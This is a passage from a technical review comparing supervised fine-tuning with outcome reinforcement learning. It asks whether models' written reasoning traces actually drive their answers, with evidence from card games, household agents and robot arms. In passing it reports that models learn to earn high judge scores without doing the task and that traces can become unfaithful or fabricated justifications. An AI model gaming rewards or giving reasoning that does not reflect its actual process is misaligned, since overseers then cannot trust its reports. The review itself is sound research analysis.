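| SFT with traces | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT with traces, varied rules | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT with traces | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Their own figures support this only in part. Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule, but on the original test, with face cards worth 11 to 13, it still solved only 6% of hands. That test also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands never contained, and here it was the traces that helped. (In Sokoban the traces were not enough, and Llama needed varied prompts to cope with renamed commands.)

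The gap between 0% and 86% is the best evidence in this dispute that written reasoning is functional, because the two models differ in whether they learned to write traces. The gap came from imitation, which counts against the idea that SFT can only teach a model to recite. But the traces came from a Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same game by outcome RL, and they kept only the traces that ended in correct answers. So the result shows that SFT can pass on a skill found by RL, but not whether SFT could have produced that skill without RL. They also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same tests, which inflates the scores in every row.

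In the prompts that Chu and colleagues print as examples of the new rule, the task description gives face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but the output format counts them as 10. This contradiction may only be a slip in the figures. Lin and colleagues' replication used prompts that state the rule consistently, and SFT on bare answers still failed, so the failure doesn't depend on the contradiction.

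### Forgetting and recovery

Unchanging prompts can't fully explain the difference, because the RL copies in the original study also trained under a single rule. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) examined how the difference develops by testing the same Llama model on the same card game at many points during SFT.

By checkpoint 50, the model had learned the response format. Its accuracy under the new face-card values peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, even as accuracy under the old values kept rising. RL applied to later checkpoints recovered some of the lost ability but rarely exceeded the early peak. On this account, SFT first teaches arithmetic that works under either rule and then overwrites it, and RL partly restores it. But a developer could find the peak only by testing on the new rule, so RL is still useful when the developer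 doesn't know in advance what will change.

RL restored performance only when it started from checkpoints 420 to 1200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the old rule. Outside this range, the model's attempts differ too little for RL to learn much from comparing them. Jin and colleagues also note that when a hand has several correct equations, SFT lowers the probability of any missing from the demonstrations, whereas an outcome reward rewards every correct equation.

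*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports this view with evidence from the models' internal features. SFT quickly introduced specialised features, while RL mostly preserved those of the original model. Disabling a small set of features made the RL model worse, and strengthening them in the original model improved it on tasks outside the training data. These results favour preservation as the reason for RL's advantage, but they do not show whether the features affect answers through the written trace.

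*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) defends the original slogan, arguing that the SFT objective itself causes memorisation. Its main evidence is the experiment in which Chu and colleagues added failed attempts to the demonstrations and SFT performance still declined. But those demonstrations all used the same face-card rule, so unchanging prompts could still be the cause.

### Better demonstrations

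If SFT generalises poorly because of its demonstrations, better ones should make it generalise. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but not much elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. A model trained on the same demonstrations without the exploratory reasoning reached only 48.3%.

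They also trained the model only on Countdown, a game much like the four-card one, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With long traces, this raised a mathematics score from 77.8% to 91.5% and the science score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model presumably carried over the habit of trying, checking and backing up. A much smaller model trained on the mathematics traces gained little or nothing but kept producing long responses, which looks more like copying a style.

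Jin and colleagues' results are more consistent with the finding that longer SFT helps than they first appear. They saw the decline again when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on long mathematics traces. The model's average on six other tests fell from 55.3 at its best to 51.1, and RL brought it back to 54.6. But most of that fall came from tests of instruction following, truthfulness and safety, while scores on the three tests of knowledge and reasoning each fell by less than 1.5 points. Ren and colleagues also found that long traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

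Ren and colleagues found that SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests when both used the same model, problems and number of updates. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. SFT also had the advantage of training on traces from a stronger model.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that such comparisons rarely give both methods the same amount of data. In their setup, RL trained on eight generated attempts per mathematics problem and SFT on one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT scored lower. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, closed most of the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest. SFT did better than RL when a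 tenth of its data came from a larger model and the rest from the RL-trained one.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to rare solution methods. Larger datasets contained more of them, and models trained on those datasets used them more often in unrelated tests. But as with the card traces, the best demonstrations came mostly from a model already trained with RL.

Their averages also partly measure whether a model answers in a readable format. On a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1%, while the RL model scored 45.7%. A lack of reasoning ability would not explain a score that far below chance. Some Qwen models may also recall answers to mathematics benchmarks, which makes their mathematics scores harder to interpret.

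Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that more data is not always better. GRPO in effect skips the hardest examples, because no attempt at them succeeds, whereas SFT forces the model to fit them. They sorted image tasks by whether a model's eight attempts were all correct, mixed or all wrong, and ran SFT on each group separately. Training on the hardest photographs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.1 points on similar photographs but lowered it by 14.1 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. Training on the mixed group raised the score by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic versions.

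SFT without the hard examples transferred better than RL. This supports example selection as the explanation, at least for naming objects in images. The effects were much smaller when the model had to locate objects. Hou and colleagues found some support in mathematics, where leaving out problems that the model never solved during RL improved transfer even though it shrank the dataset.

How well a model generalises after RL depends partly on the demonstrations it imitated first. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) applied identical RL to models that had imitated either varied or similar traces. On puzzle environments absent from the SFT data, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher with varied traces.

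### Fixed rationales against outcome RL

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on problems that call for the best explanation of some evidence, such as working out who committed a murder. Both methods drew on the same pool of problems and used the same response format. The SFT model imitated fixed, machine-written rationales, while the RL model received a reward only for correct answers. The table shows the average change across 11 tasks that neither model had trained on.

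| Starting model | SFT on fixed rationales | RL on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.4 points | +5.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.4 points | +3.8 points |

This supports the original claim that practice with an outcome reward transfers better than imitation. But for the DeepSeek model, nearly three quarters of the total gain comes from murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 56.4%. The average gain on the other ten tasks is 1.1 points. RL also generated four attempts at each problem, so, as Hou and colleagues suggest, the quantity of data could explain part of the difference.

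Salimi and colleagues had a language model grade the DeepSeek model's traces as well. After RL on correct answers alone, the model backtracked more and ruled out more alternatives in its traces, but it considered slightly fewer explanations and moved less clearly from evidence to conclusion. Adding rewards for covering the evidence and for reasoning in the right direction increased the average gain from 3.8 to 7.3 points. Better traces came with better answers, which fits the dependence hypothesis, though a masking test would be more direct.

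Answers can also improve without good traces. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models judged which of several research ideas would do better. Their accuracy was 37.5% after SFT on written reasoning, and outcome RL then raised it to about 71%. The traces stayed coherent with one RL method but shrank with another to unfounded justifications, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when the model had no information about dates. Both methods reached about the same accuracy, and a model trained by SFT to answer without reasoning did better than either. For this task, the bypass hypothesis looks more plausible.

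## Card-game and household agents whose reasoning collapsed

In the four-card game that Chu and colleagues used, the model writes a whole equation in one response. Other agents take many moves to reach their goal and write a reasoning trace before each one. When several such agents were trained with outcome RL, their traces turned into stock phrases that no longer fitted the situation.

### Early gains from traces

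Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, trained LLaVA, an open 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on four small games and on the household chores of ALFWorld. The model wrote a trace and then a move, and a program extracted the move and carried it out. After SFT, they trained the model with PPO on rewards from the game, a method known as RL4VLM. They also trained copies that gave their moves without a trace. The table shows success rates, using each RL copy's best score during training.

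| Task | Before RL | RL with traces | RL without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine: step a number up or down to a target | 24.8% | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| EZPoints: make 12 from two cards | 23.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Points24: make 24 from four cards | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ALFWorld chores | 17.7% | 21.7% | 16.3% |

In NumberLine and EZPoints, LLaVA learned far more when it wrote traces. In blackjack, where the only choice is whether to take another card, it did just as well without them. Although traces helped LLaVA on NumberLine, the task doesn't require them, since a conventional network that wrote no text reached 87.1%.

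Zhai and colleagues also changed how much the traces counted in training. PPO adjusts the log-probability of a response, which is a sum over its tokens, and the trace contributes nearly all of that sum. In Points24 the trace averaged −37.6 and the move about 0. They therefore used

log p(response) = *λ* × log p(trace) + log p(move | trace)

With *λ* = 1, every token counts equally, and with *λ* = 0, the trace gets no credit. NumberLine training worked when *λ* was between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 and below and at 0.7 and above. The failure at low values suggests the model needed some reward for its traces as well as its moves.

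A log-probability of about 0 means the move was almost certain once the model had written the trace. The prompt encouraged traces that end by naming the move, so the model may have just copied it from there.

### The same thought for different cards

Wei and colleagues applied RL4VLM to Points24 and ALFWorld, the two tasks where it had achieved least. Neither task's rewards depend on the reasoning trace. In Points24, the agent sees four cards and an unfinished formula, and adds one symbol per move. Writing (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 takes ten moves, including the final equals sign. The agent earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for a wrong formula or for each illegal move, such as playing a number that isn't in the hand. The game ends after at most 20 moves. In ALFWorld, the agent earns 50 points for finishing a chore and 1 for each subgoal, and loses 1 for an illegal command.

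During training, the traces became repetitive and stopped matching the images. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. In their main example, the agent wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" and played a 10 regardless of the cards and the formula. In ALFWorld, an agent looking for a keychain kept writing that the image contained nothing useful, then chose to look around again.

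A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model collapsed in much the same way as the 7-billion one, and training for 30,000 moves instead of 15,000 didn't help. The final success rates alone would not have revealed the problem, because the smaller model had so little to lose. Its rate on Points24 went from 3.0% to 2.5%. In ALFWorld it went from 6% to 4%, in a harder version than Zhai and colleagues had used. (Wei and colleagues removed the written scene descriptions, because models had been relying on them and neglecting the images.)

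In one printed game, the agent's list of its four cards changed from move to move, although the cards stayed the same. At one point it wrote that it held 10, 7, 6 and 2 and planned (10 − 7) × (2 + 6), which does equal 24. It then tried to play the 7, which was illegal because it had no 7. It spent the rest of the game trying to play 7s, 8s and a 2.

The agent's moves matched its traces, but the traces no longer depended on the cards. In the notation used earlier, p(*z* | *x*) had become nearly the same for every input *x*, while the move still appeared to follow from *z*. The bypass hypothesis does not predict this pattern. A model can therefore act on its written reasoning and fail because of it. Wei and colleagues did not run a masking test, so the only evidence that the moves depended on the traces is that the two agreed.

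The opposite failure, a correct answer after wrong reasoning, also occurs. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied models that are shown an image and must draw a box around the object a person needs. After outcome RL, the models sometimes boxed the right object even though their reasoning had pointed to a different one. The bypass hypothesis fits these models better, since they answered correctly despite the trace.

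### Correcting the traces

Wei and colleagues argue that the trace needs supervision of its own, and their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds it at every move:

1. The agent looks at the cards and writes a trace and a move.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, checks whether the trace reads the cards correctly, aims for a valid formula and picks a suitable next symbol. It can call a program that lists every formula equal to 24.
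3. If the trace is wrong, GPT-4o rewrites it.
4. The agent learns to imitate the corrected traces by SFT, while PPO trains its moves on the game's rewards.

The imitation step uses all corrections collected so far, so that the agent doesn't forget earlier ones. GTR also rewards correct formatting and ends a game early once it can no longer be won.

On Points24, GTR raised the success rate to 17.5%, compared with 2.5% for outcome RL alone. The agent also outperformed its corrector, GPT-4o, which reached 13.5% when it played the game itself with the same program. In ALFWorld, GTR's success rate was 17%, compared with 4% for outcome RL.

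Imitating the corrected traces without RL raised success on Points24 from 3.0% to 11.0%. Because the training applied only to the traces, this gain is some evidence that better traces lead to better moves. But learning to list the cards correctly may also have improved the model's perception of the image, which could improve its moves directly. The corrected traces also include the next symbol of a formula that a program has already solved, so they supply the answer along with the reasoning. When GPT-4o had no access to the program, the agent did not improve.

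A simpler option is to have a judge model score each trace and add the score to the reward. When Wei and colleagues tried this, total points rose somewhat but success rates did not. Rule-based scores also failed. A low score from the judge indicates an error but doesn't identify it, for example that the agent mistook a 2 for a 7, and an agent that almost never writes a good trace has few high scores to learn from. They also point out that large models are good at finding ways to earn high judge scores without doing the task.

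The guidance had to continue throughout training. When the weight on imitation was gradually reduced, the agent did not make the same gains, and its traces could collapse again. Outcome reward was apparently not enough to maintain good traces, even after the agent had learned to write them.

### A teacher made from earlier checkpoints

GTR depends on a capable corrector. The agent reached only 6.5% on Points24 when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced GPT-4o. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the outside model with a teacher built from the agent itself. The method saves the agent's weights after each update, then merges all the saved versions into one model, roughly by averaging them. The merged model played better and more steadily than the latest version.

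The agent can learn from this teacher by imitating the traces it writes for the same cards, as in GTR. The teacher can also compute the probability it assigns to the agent's own trace, and the agent loses reward when the two models' probabilities differ. This second method is a KL penalty like the one described earlier, but its reference model improves during training. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model than LLaVA. The ALFWorld figures are the best scores during training.

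| Training | Points24 | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.0% | 8% |
| Outcome RL | 3.5% | 8% |
| GTR with GPT-4o | 44.5% | 16% |
| GTR-Turbo, imitating the teacher's traces | 48.0% | 12% |
| GTR-Turbo, KL penalty | 53.5% | 15% |

The fall from 22.0% to 3.5% is better evidence of harm than the original LLaVA result, because this agent had real skill to lose. All the Points24 runs ended hopeless games early, so this can't explain GTR's advantage.

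The result also partly counters the objection that GTR's corrected traces reveal the solution. The merged teacher has no program for solving the game and contains only what the agent has learned, yet the agent more than doubled its starting success rate. Keeping the traces stable seems to have been enough for outcome reward to work. A KL penalty towards the fixed starting model did not produce the same steady improvement.

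Training only on successful attempts, as STaR does, failed on Points24 because the agent produced too few of them. *GTR-Turbo* warns that its own method can fail for the same reason when the starting success rate is below about 5%, and that an outside teacher is still needed in that case.

### Fading and templated reasoning

Text-only agents have similar problems. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on several games. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options named after professions, such as teacher and engineer, whose payoffs differ in size and risk. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, takes several turns. Performance in both games improved at first and then collapsed as the agents fell back on a few fixed phrases, which Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". Performance did not collapse on a shopping task, where the model did well from the start.

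They then used a more stable version of their training method to compare agents that wrote traces with agents trained without them. In Bandit, the agent with traces scored 100% on new professions, and the one without scored 81%. In Sokoban, the agent with traces scored 21.5% and the one without scored 20.7%, but when the symbols on the board changed, the agent without traces did better, at 26.2% against 18.8%. Over 200 rounds of training, the average Sokoban trace shrank from 307 tokens to 90. Some successful agents wrote about board positions that did not exist. The Sokoban result is closer to the bypass hypothesis than the Points24 collapse was, because the traces barely improved the agent's score.

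A follow-up by an overlapping group, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, explains why developers may overlook such failures. They often monitor entropy, which measures how much a model's traces vary. But traces can vary for two reasons:

H(*Z*) = I(*X*; *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)

The total variety of traces, H(*Z*), is the variety due to differences between inputs, I(*X*; *Z*), plus the variety among attempts at the same input, H(*Z* | *X*). An agent that gives every input the same empty plan in varied wording has a high H(*Z* | *X*) but an I(*X*; *Z*) near zero. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse. The collapse in Points24 was different because the traces lost their variety altogether.

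To detect this collapse, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to a trace after each input in a batch. A trace that responds to its input should be most probable after the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, purely templated traces would pass this test 1.6% of the time. In training, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the measure correlated moderately with success (0.39 for the best version), while entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

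Their explanation is that in many training tasks all attempts score about the same, so the reward provides little signal. The KL penalty and a bonus for varied output still act equally on every trace, and gradually erase the differences between traces for different inputs. To test this, Wang and colleagues ranked Sokoban puzzles by how much the rewards of different attempts varied and trained a separate copy of the model on each quarter. The two quarters with the most variation gave success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The traces also became less specific to their inputs, with the measure falling from 0.95 to 0.73. This is better evidence for the explanation than the lower success rates, which would be expected from puzzles that provide less signal.

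Training only on the puzzles with varied rewards raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9%. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, it raised the success rate of a model that was shown images from 19.5% to 79.0%. This filtering had little effect or did slight harm in some other settings, particularly where all puzzles gave similarly varied rewards.

*RAGEN-2* also treats shorter traces as a sign of template collapse, because length fell in all eight training runs it examined. However, one of those was a Sokoban run with the filter, so traces can shrink even with the remedy in place, and a shorter trace may just contain less padding.

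### Why a similar card game improved

Chu and colleagues also trained a model to make 24 from images of four cards, and outcome RL improved it modestly. The most obvious difference is starting skill. LLaVA began Points24 at 3.0%. If a game lasts 10 to 20 moves, 15,000 moves make 750 to 1,500 games, and at that rate it would have won only about 20 to 45 of them. Some deals also have no solution, so even perfect play would earn nothing on them.

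Rare success can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at a 22% success rate, which would give it hundreds of wins to learn from, and still collapsed. A low starting rate doesn't always prevent learning either. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), GRPO raised a small text-only Qwen model from 4.1% to 72.8% on ALFWorld. That agent didn't have to interpret images, and its success rate doesn't show whether its traces stayed sensible.

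The length of the game probably matters more than the choice of model, since two sizes of LLaVA and a newer Qwen model all collapsed. Wei and colleagues found almost no collapse in shorter games, where the same LLaVA model trained by the same method improved from 25.5% to 40.1% at blackjack and from 39% to 48% at EZPoints. In a long game, one reward has to guide many traces, which makes the problem of shared credit worse. By contrast, the model in Chu and colleagues' experiment wrote only one short list of cards per equation.

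The feedback also differed, in that Chu and colleagues' model could retry after an error message, while an illegal move in Points24 costs a point and leaves the agent with the same cards and formula. Chu and colleagues also penalised misreading the cards, the mistake that ruined the printed Points24 game.

These comparisons suggest that game length and feedback explain the collapse better than starting skill does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate the causes. Rerunning Points24 with the penalty for misread cards, and nothing else changed, would show whether outcome RL needs a full corrector or only a check on what the agent sees.

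## A robot arm trained to think before it moves

In the card games, the agents' traces stopped matching the cards. A robot arm can fail in a different way, by describing the scene correctly and then moving as it would have without the description. Yin and colleagues looked for this failure in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short plan before each burst of movement. They conclude that traces learned by imitation don't affect how the arm moves, and that outcome RL makes the arm use them. But in their own tables, RL helped the arm about as much when they removed the trace, which gives little support to the second conclusion.

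### From a plan to a movement

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters. It starts from the public weights of π0-FAST, a robot model that goes straight from images and an instruction to movements, with no written reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained and tested it mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten:

- Object tasks: put a named item in a basket.
- Spatial tasks: pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position.
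- Goal tasks: carry out one of ten different instructions, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack.
- Long tasks: mostly chores with several parts.

The annotation method described earlier produced written reasoning for 273,465 frames. Each note had to stay under 50 words, give the positions of the relevant objects in the image and lead up to the next subgoal. The trained model writes in the same way. In one test it dropped some butter, wrote that the butter needed to go into the basket, and picked it up again.

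The model writes the trace one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it, and then generates the next ten movements all at once. Each movement consists of seven numbers, six for the arm and one for the gripper, and all 70 numbers can depend on the trace and on each other. When Yin and colleagues instead made π0-FAST generate its reasoning and movements as a single stream of tokens, its success rate fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and each decision took four times as long.

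After SFT, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 96.8% of attempts. Much of its lead over π0-FAST seems to come from the new way of producing movements, because the same design reached 92.7% when trained without traces.

In the RL stage, which uses GRPO, the arm attempts tasks in a simulator and receives

reward = *α*ₛ × success + *α*_f × format

where success and format are each 1 or 0 and the weight on format is small. The arm earns nothing extra for moving as its trace describes, although some driving models do get a reward for such agreement.

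RL had little room to improve the LIBERO score, which went from 96.8% to 97.0%. It helped more on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulator for two-armed robots, where average success on twelve tasks rose from 52.5% to 59.3%. The scores alone don't show whether the traces contributed to that improvement.

### Restricting the joints

A robot can do familiar tasks from habit, so Yin and colleagues also tested the arm with its joint movement restricted, which should make habit less reliable. A plan such as "pick up the butter" is still right, but the arm has to carry it out by a different path. They also ran a masking test, replacing the trace with an empty pair of markers.

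| Model | Trace at test time | Normal joints | Restricted joints | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | never written | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA after SFT | written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA after SFT | removed | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA after RL | written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA after RL | removed | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues base their argument on the last column. After SFT, the model lost 32.0 points under the restriction, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model that never reasons. They infer that the imitated traces did not help the arm adapt, and call them "fake reasoning". After RL, the model lost 24.4 points with the trace and 27.7 without it. They take this as evidence that RL had turned the trace into a working plan.

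The comparison with π0-FAST is a poor test of the traces. The two models' success rates fell by similar amounts but started at very different levels, and with restricted joints the SFT model's rate was still 10.9 points higher. The models also produce movements differently, so neither the similar falls nor the difference in success rates can be attributed to reasoning.

The masking results are more informative, and they count against the paper's interpretation. With restricted joints, removing the trace lowered the SFT model's score by 4.3 points (64.8% to 60.5%). If the traces had no effect on its actions, the drop should have been close to zero. The unfamiliar empty markers probably don't explain it, since they caused a drop of only 0.4 points with normal joints. After RL, removing the trace lowered the score by 3.8 points (72.6% to 68.8%), so the arm did not become more dependent on its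 traces.

The same table shows that, under the restriction, RL raised success by 7.8 points when the model wrote its traces and by 8.3 points when it didn't. The arm could therefore use nearly all of what it learned from practice without the text. It may, for instance, have learned better movements for recovering from a missed grasp. Under the dependence hypothesis, removing the trace should do more harm after RL than before, but it didn't here.

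In three of the four task groups, removing the trace reduced success more after RL than before. The drop grew from 1.8 to 3.4 points for Object, from 3.4 to 4.0 for Spatial and from 3.6 to 5.2 for Goal. In the Long tasks, where a plan ought to matter most, it shrank from 8.2 to 2.8. All of these changes could be chance. Assuming 500 independent attempts per group, as in the main LIBERO test, the margin of error is about 4 points either way for the change in the overall drop, about 6 for Object and between 8 and 9 for each of the other groups. RL could therefore have made the arm somewhat more dependent on its traces without the experiment detecting it.

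RL barely changed the model's score under another set of shifts, LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera angle, lighting, instruction wording and other conditions. The model scored 79.0% before RL and 79.1% after. Yin and colleagues argue that these changes mostly affect what the robot perceives, and so don't disrupt the link from plan to movement. They limit their claim to shifts that affect how the arm must carry out a plan. That is reasonable for lighting, but LIBERO-Plus also changes the arm's starting position, which also seems to require different movements. RL raised the score for that change only from 40.5% to 41.3%.

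The paper also acknowledges that its results are evidence about function, not a full account of the mechanism, and that it does not trace the process inside the network by which the text affects the robot's movements. RL took place only in simulation. Tests on a physical two-armed robot used a model trained by SFT, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks. A program also checked 1,000 traces written by the RL-trained model. Almost all mentioned a relevant object and a subgoal, but only 38% explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step. Planning for contingencies ("if the grasp fails, try again") remains future work.

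### Learning from traces without reading them

Yin and colleagues also retrained the model without traces at any stage and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The table shows success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

| Training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| With traces | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Without traces | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| Advantage of traces | 4.1 points | 3.2 points |

Yin and colleagues stress the 3.2-point advantage, which shows that the training recipe and the movement decoder don't account for all of the model's success. This is good evidence that traces are useful for something. But the advantage already existed after imitation, and RL did not enlarge it. A model at 97% has little room to improve, so the narrowing from 4.1 to 3.2 points may mean nothing. Testing the model trained without traces under the joint restriction would be more revealing, because success rates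 there are far below 100%.

These figures also suggest that the traces help mainly during training. After RL, the model with its trace removed still succeeded in 96.5% of attempts, compared with 93.8% for the model that had never learned to write one. Most of the advantage therefore remained without the trace. Learning to describe where things are and what to do next may have given the network better internal features for computing movements. Yin and colleagues suggested this in an earlier version of their paper, writing that the traces enrich the model's internal representations.

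Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested that idea directly, using DeepThinkVLA's own annotations for the LIBERO part of their study. They trained three versions of each robot model:

1. One writes a trace, and the part that produces movements can read it.
2. One learns to write the same traces, but the movement part can never see the current one.
3. One trains without traces.

Lu and colleagues call the second version TacitVLA. On all four benchmarks, three for robot arms and one for driving, it performed as well as the version that read its traces. It was also faster because it did not have to write a trace before moving. On LIBERO and the driving benchmark, writing took 53% to 70% of the time for each decision. In the two comparisons that Lu and colleagues feature, TacitVLA's success was 3.5% and 5.3% higher than that of the model trained without traces.

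According to Lu and colleagues, reading the trace might add so little because the model writes it from the same images and instruction that the movement part already receives. The text therefore contains no new information about the scene. It does provide extra computation, which would matter a great deal in a long calculation but was apparently unnecessary for the movement part in these tasks.

The exception is text that serves as memory. Some of the tasks require the robot to press a button a certain number of times, and the current image doesn't show how many presses it has already made, so the robot keeps a written log of subtasks and consults it before later movements. TacitVLA keeps the log too, but writes each entry while the arm is moving, so the text affects later movements and not the current one.

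The robot models in this study learned only by imitation, so outcome RL might still make reading the current trace worthwhile. But the results fit poorly with the view that imitated traces are no better than no reasoning, because training with the traces makes a difference even to an arm that never reads them.

### Changing what the arm reads

A reasoning trace can affect a robot's performance even if the robot doesn't need it. When Yin and colleagues replaced the traces with random text, success on LIBERO fell from 96.8% to 85.1%. Most of the drop came from the Goal tasks, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%, while success on the Object tasks fell by only 1.2 points.

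This experiment can't show what RL did, because the paper does not specify which version of the model was used. In the same table, the scores with intact traces match those of the SFT-only model in all four task groups, but the scores with traces removed match those of the RL-trained model. The table may therefore combine results from two models. Even if the random-text row came from the RL-trained model, the SFT model would need the same test to show whether RL had changed the arm's dependence on the text.

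Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made more selective changes to the traces of the released, RL-trained DeepThinkVLA. At each decision, the model wrote its trace, the researchers edited it, and the model chose its movements from the edited version. The instruction and images stayed the same. They ran 2,400 attempts for each kind of edit. With unedited traces, the model succeeded in 95.4% of attempts.

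Swapping the names of objects in the trace lowered success to 87.0%. Success fell by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks, and from 96.7% to 51.7% on putting the wine bottle on the rack. Most other edits made little difference, including shuffling the sentences, exchanging left and right, and replacing the whole trace with filler words. The arm apparently found positions by sight and took little from the text except the names of objects.

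Having a large language model rewrite the traces into plausible but wrong plans also had little effect, lowering success by 0.5 points. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the rewritten plans keeping many of the original object names. If so, a plan can be wrong in most respects with little effect on the arm's success, which suggests that the arm does not follow the plan step by step.

A revised version of the paper also altered the instruction, using only the Goal tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the image does not show which one the robot should do. The table shows success at the original task.

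| | Correct trace | Trace with wrong objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Instruction with wrong objects | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the model wrote its own trace from an instruction that named the wrong objects, the arm did the original task only 11.5% of the time. With the same wrong instruction but the correct trace, this rose to 59.3%. For turning on the stove, success rose from 3.3% to 90.0%. The arm's movements therefore depend heavily on the trace when it conflicts with the instruction, which rules out the strictest form of the bypass hypothesis for this model.

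The instruction also had a strong influence of its own. Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. It stayed 38.0 points below, and they report the prediction as falsified. Part of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the instruction and the trace, since the model never had to reconcile the two in ordinary use.

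They also made videos of five attempts at turning on the stove with the correct instruction and an altered trace. In three, the trace named something that was not on the table, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm reached for the wrong objects. One of these traces included a step to turn the knob on the cream cheese. The arm never touched the stove's knob and ran out of time. Five attempts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the arm follows a wrong name mainly when it can see the object.

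These results are compatible with the small effect of removing the trace. In ordinary use, the trace repeats an object name that is already in the instruction, so the arm loses little without it. If the trace names a different object, the arm may follow the trace. The study does not include an SFT-only model for comparison, so it does not show which training stage produced this dependence. Imitation alone could have produced it, because in the demonstrations the arm nearly always reaches next for the object named in the trace.

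### Other rewards and other traces

Two related projects changed either the reward or what the trace can do. *RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for matching a recorded movement, not for completing a task. The model is given a frame from a robot recording, writes some reasoning and then predicts the recorded movement as a series of tokens. Its accuracy score is the share of the series it gets right before its first mistake, so if the first mistake in a ten-token movement is at the fourth token, the score is 0.3. The reward is the average of this score and a score for correct formatting. A different movement that would also have worked gets a lower reward. Because the reinforcement learning targets a demonstration, the method falls somewhere between SFT and the outcome RL used for DeepThinkVLA.

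After this training, Kim and colleagues froze the model and attached a new module that turns its internal features into movements. They trained the module on the recordings for each benchmark. The table shows average success on LIBERO.

| Training of the underlying model | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73.9% |
| SFT | 78.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on reasoning and movements | 67.7% |
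| SFT, then RL on matching movements | 86.8% |

The contrast between the last two rows resembles the card game results, where more SFT worsened performance under changed conditions and RL improved it. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar cause, in which what the model learned by imitating one set of recordings transferred poorly to LIBERO and the model forgot some of its general abilities. Most of the gain from RL came from the Goal tasks, where success rose from 59.0% to 87.2%, while success on the Object tasks fell slightly.

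The headline improvement of 17.5% is relative to the original model's 73.9% success rate. RL improved success by 8.1 points, or about 10%, over the preceding SFT stage. On a physical arm, success rose from 55.2% after SFT to 66.7% after RL. That gain came entirely from two of the four tasks, as scores on the other two did not change.

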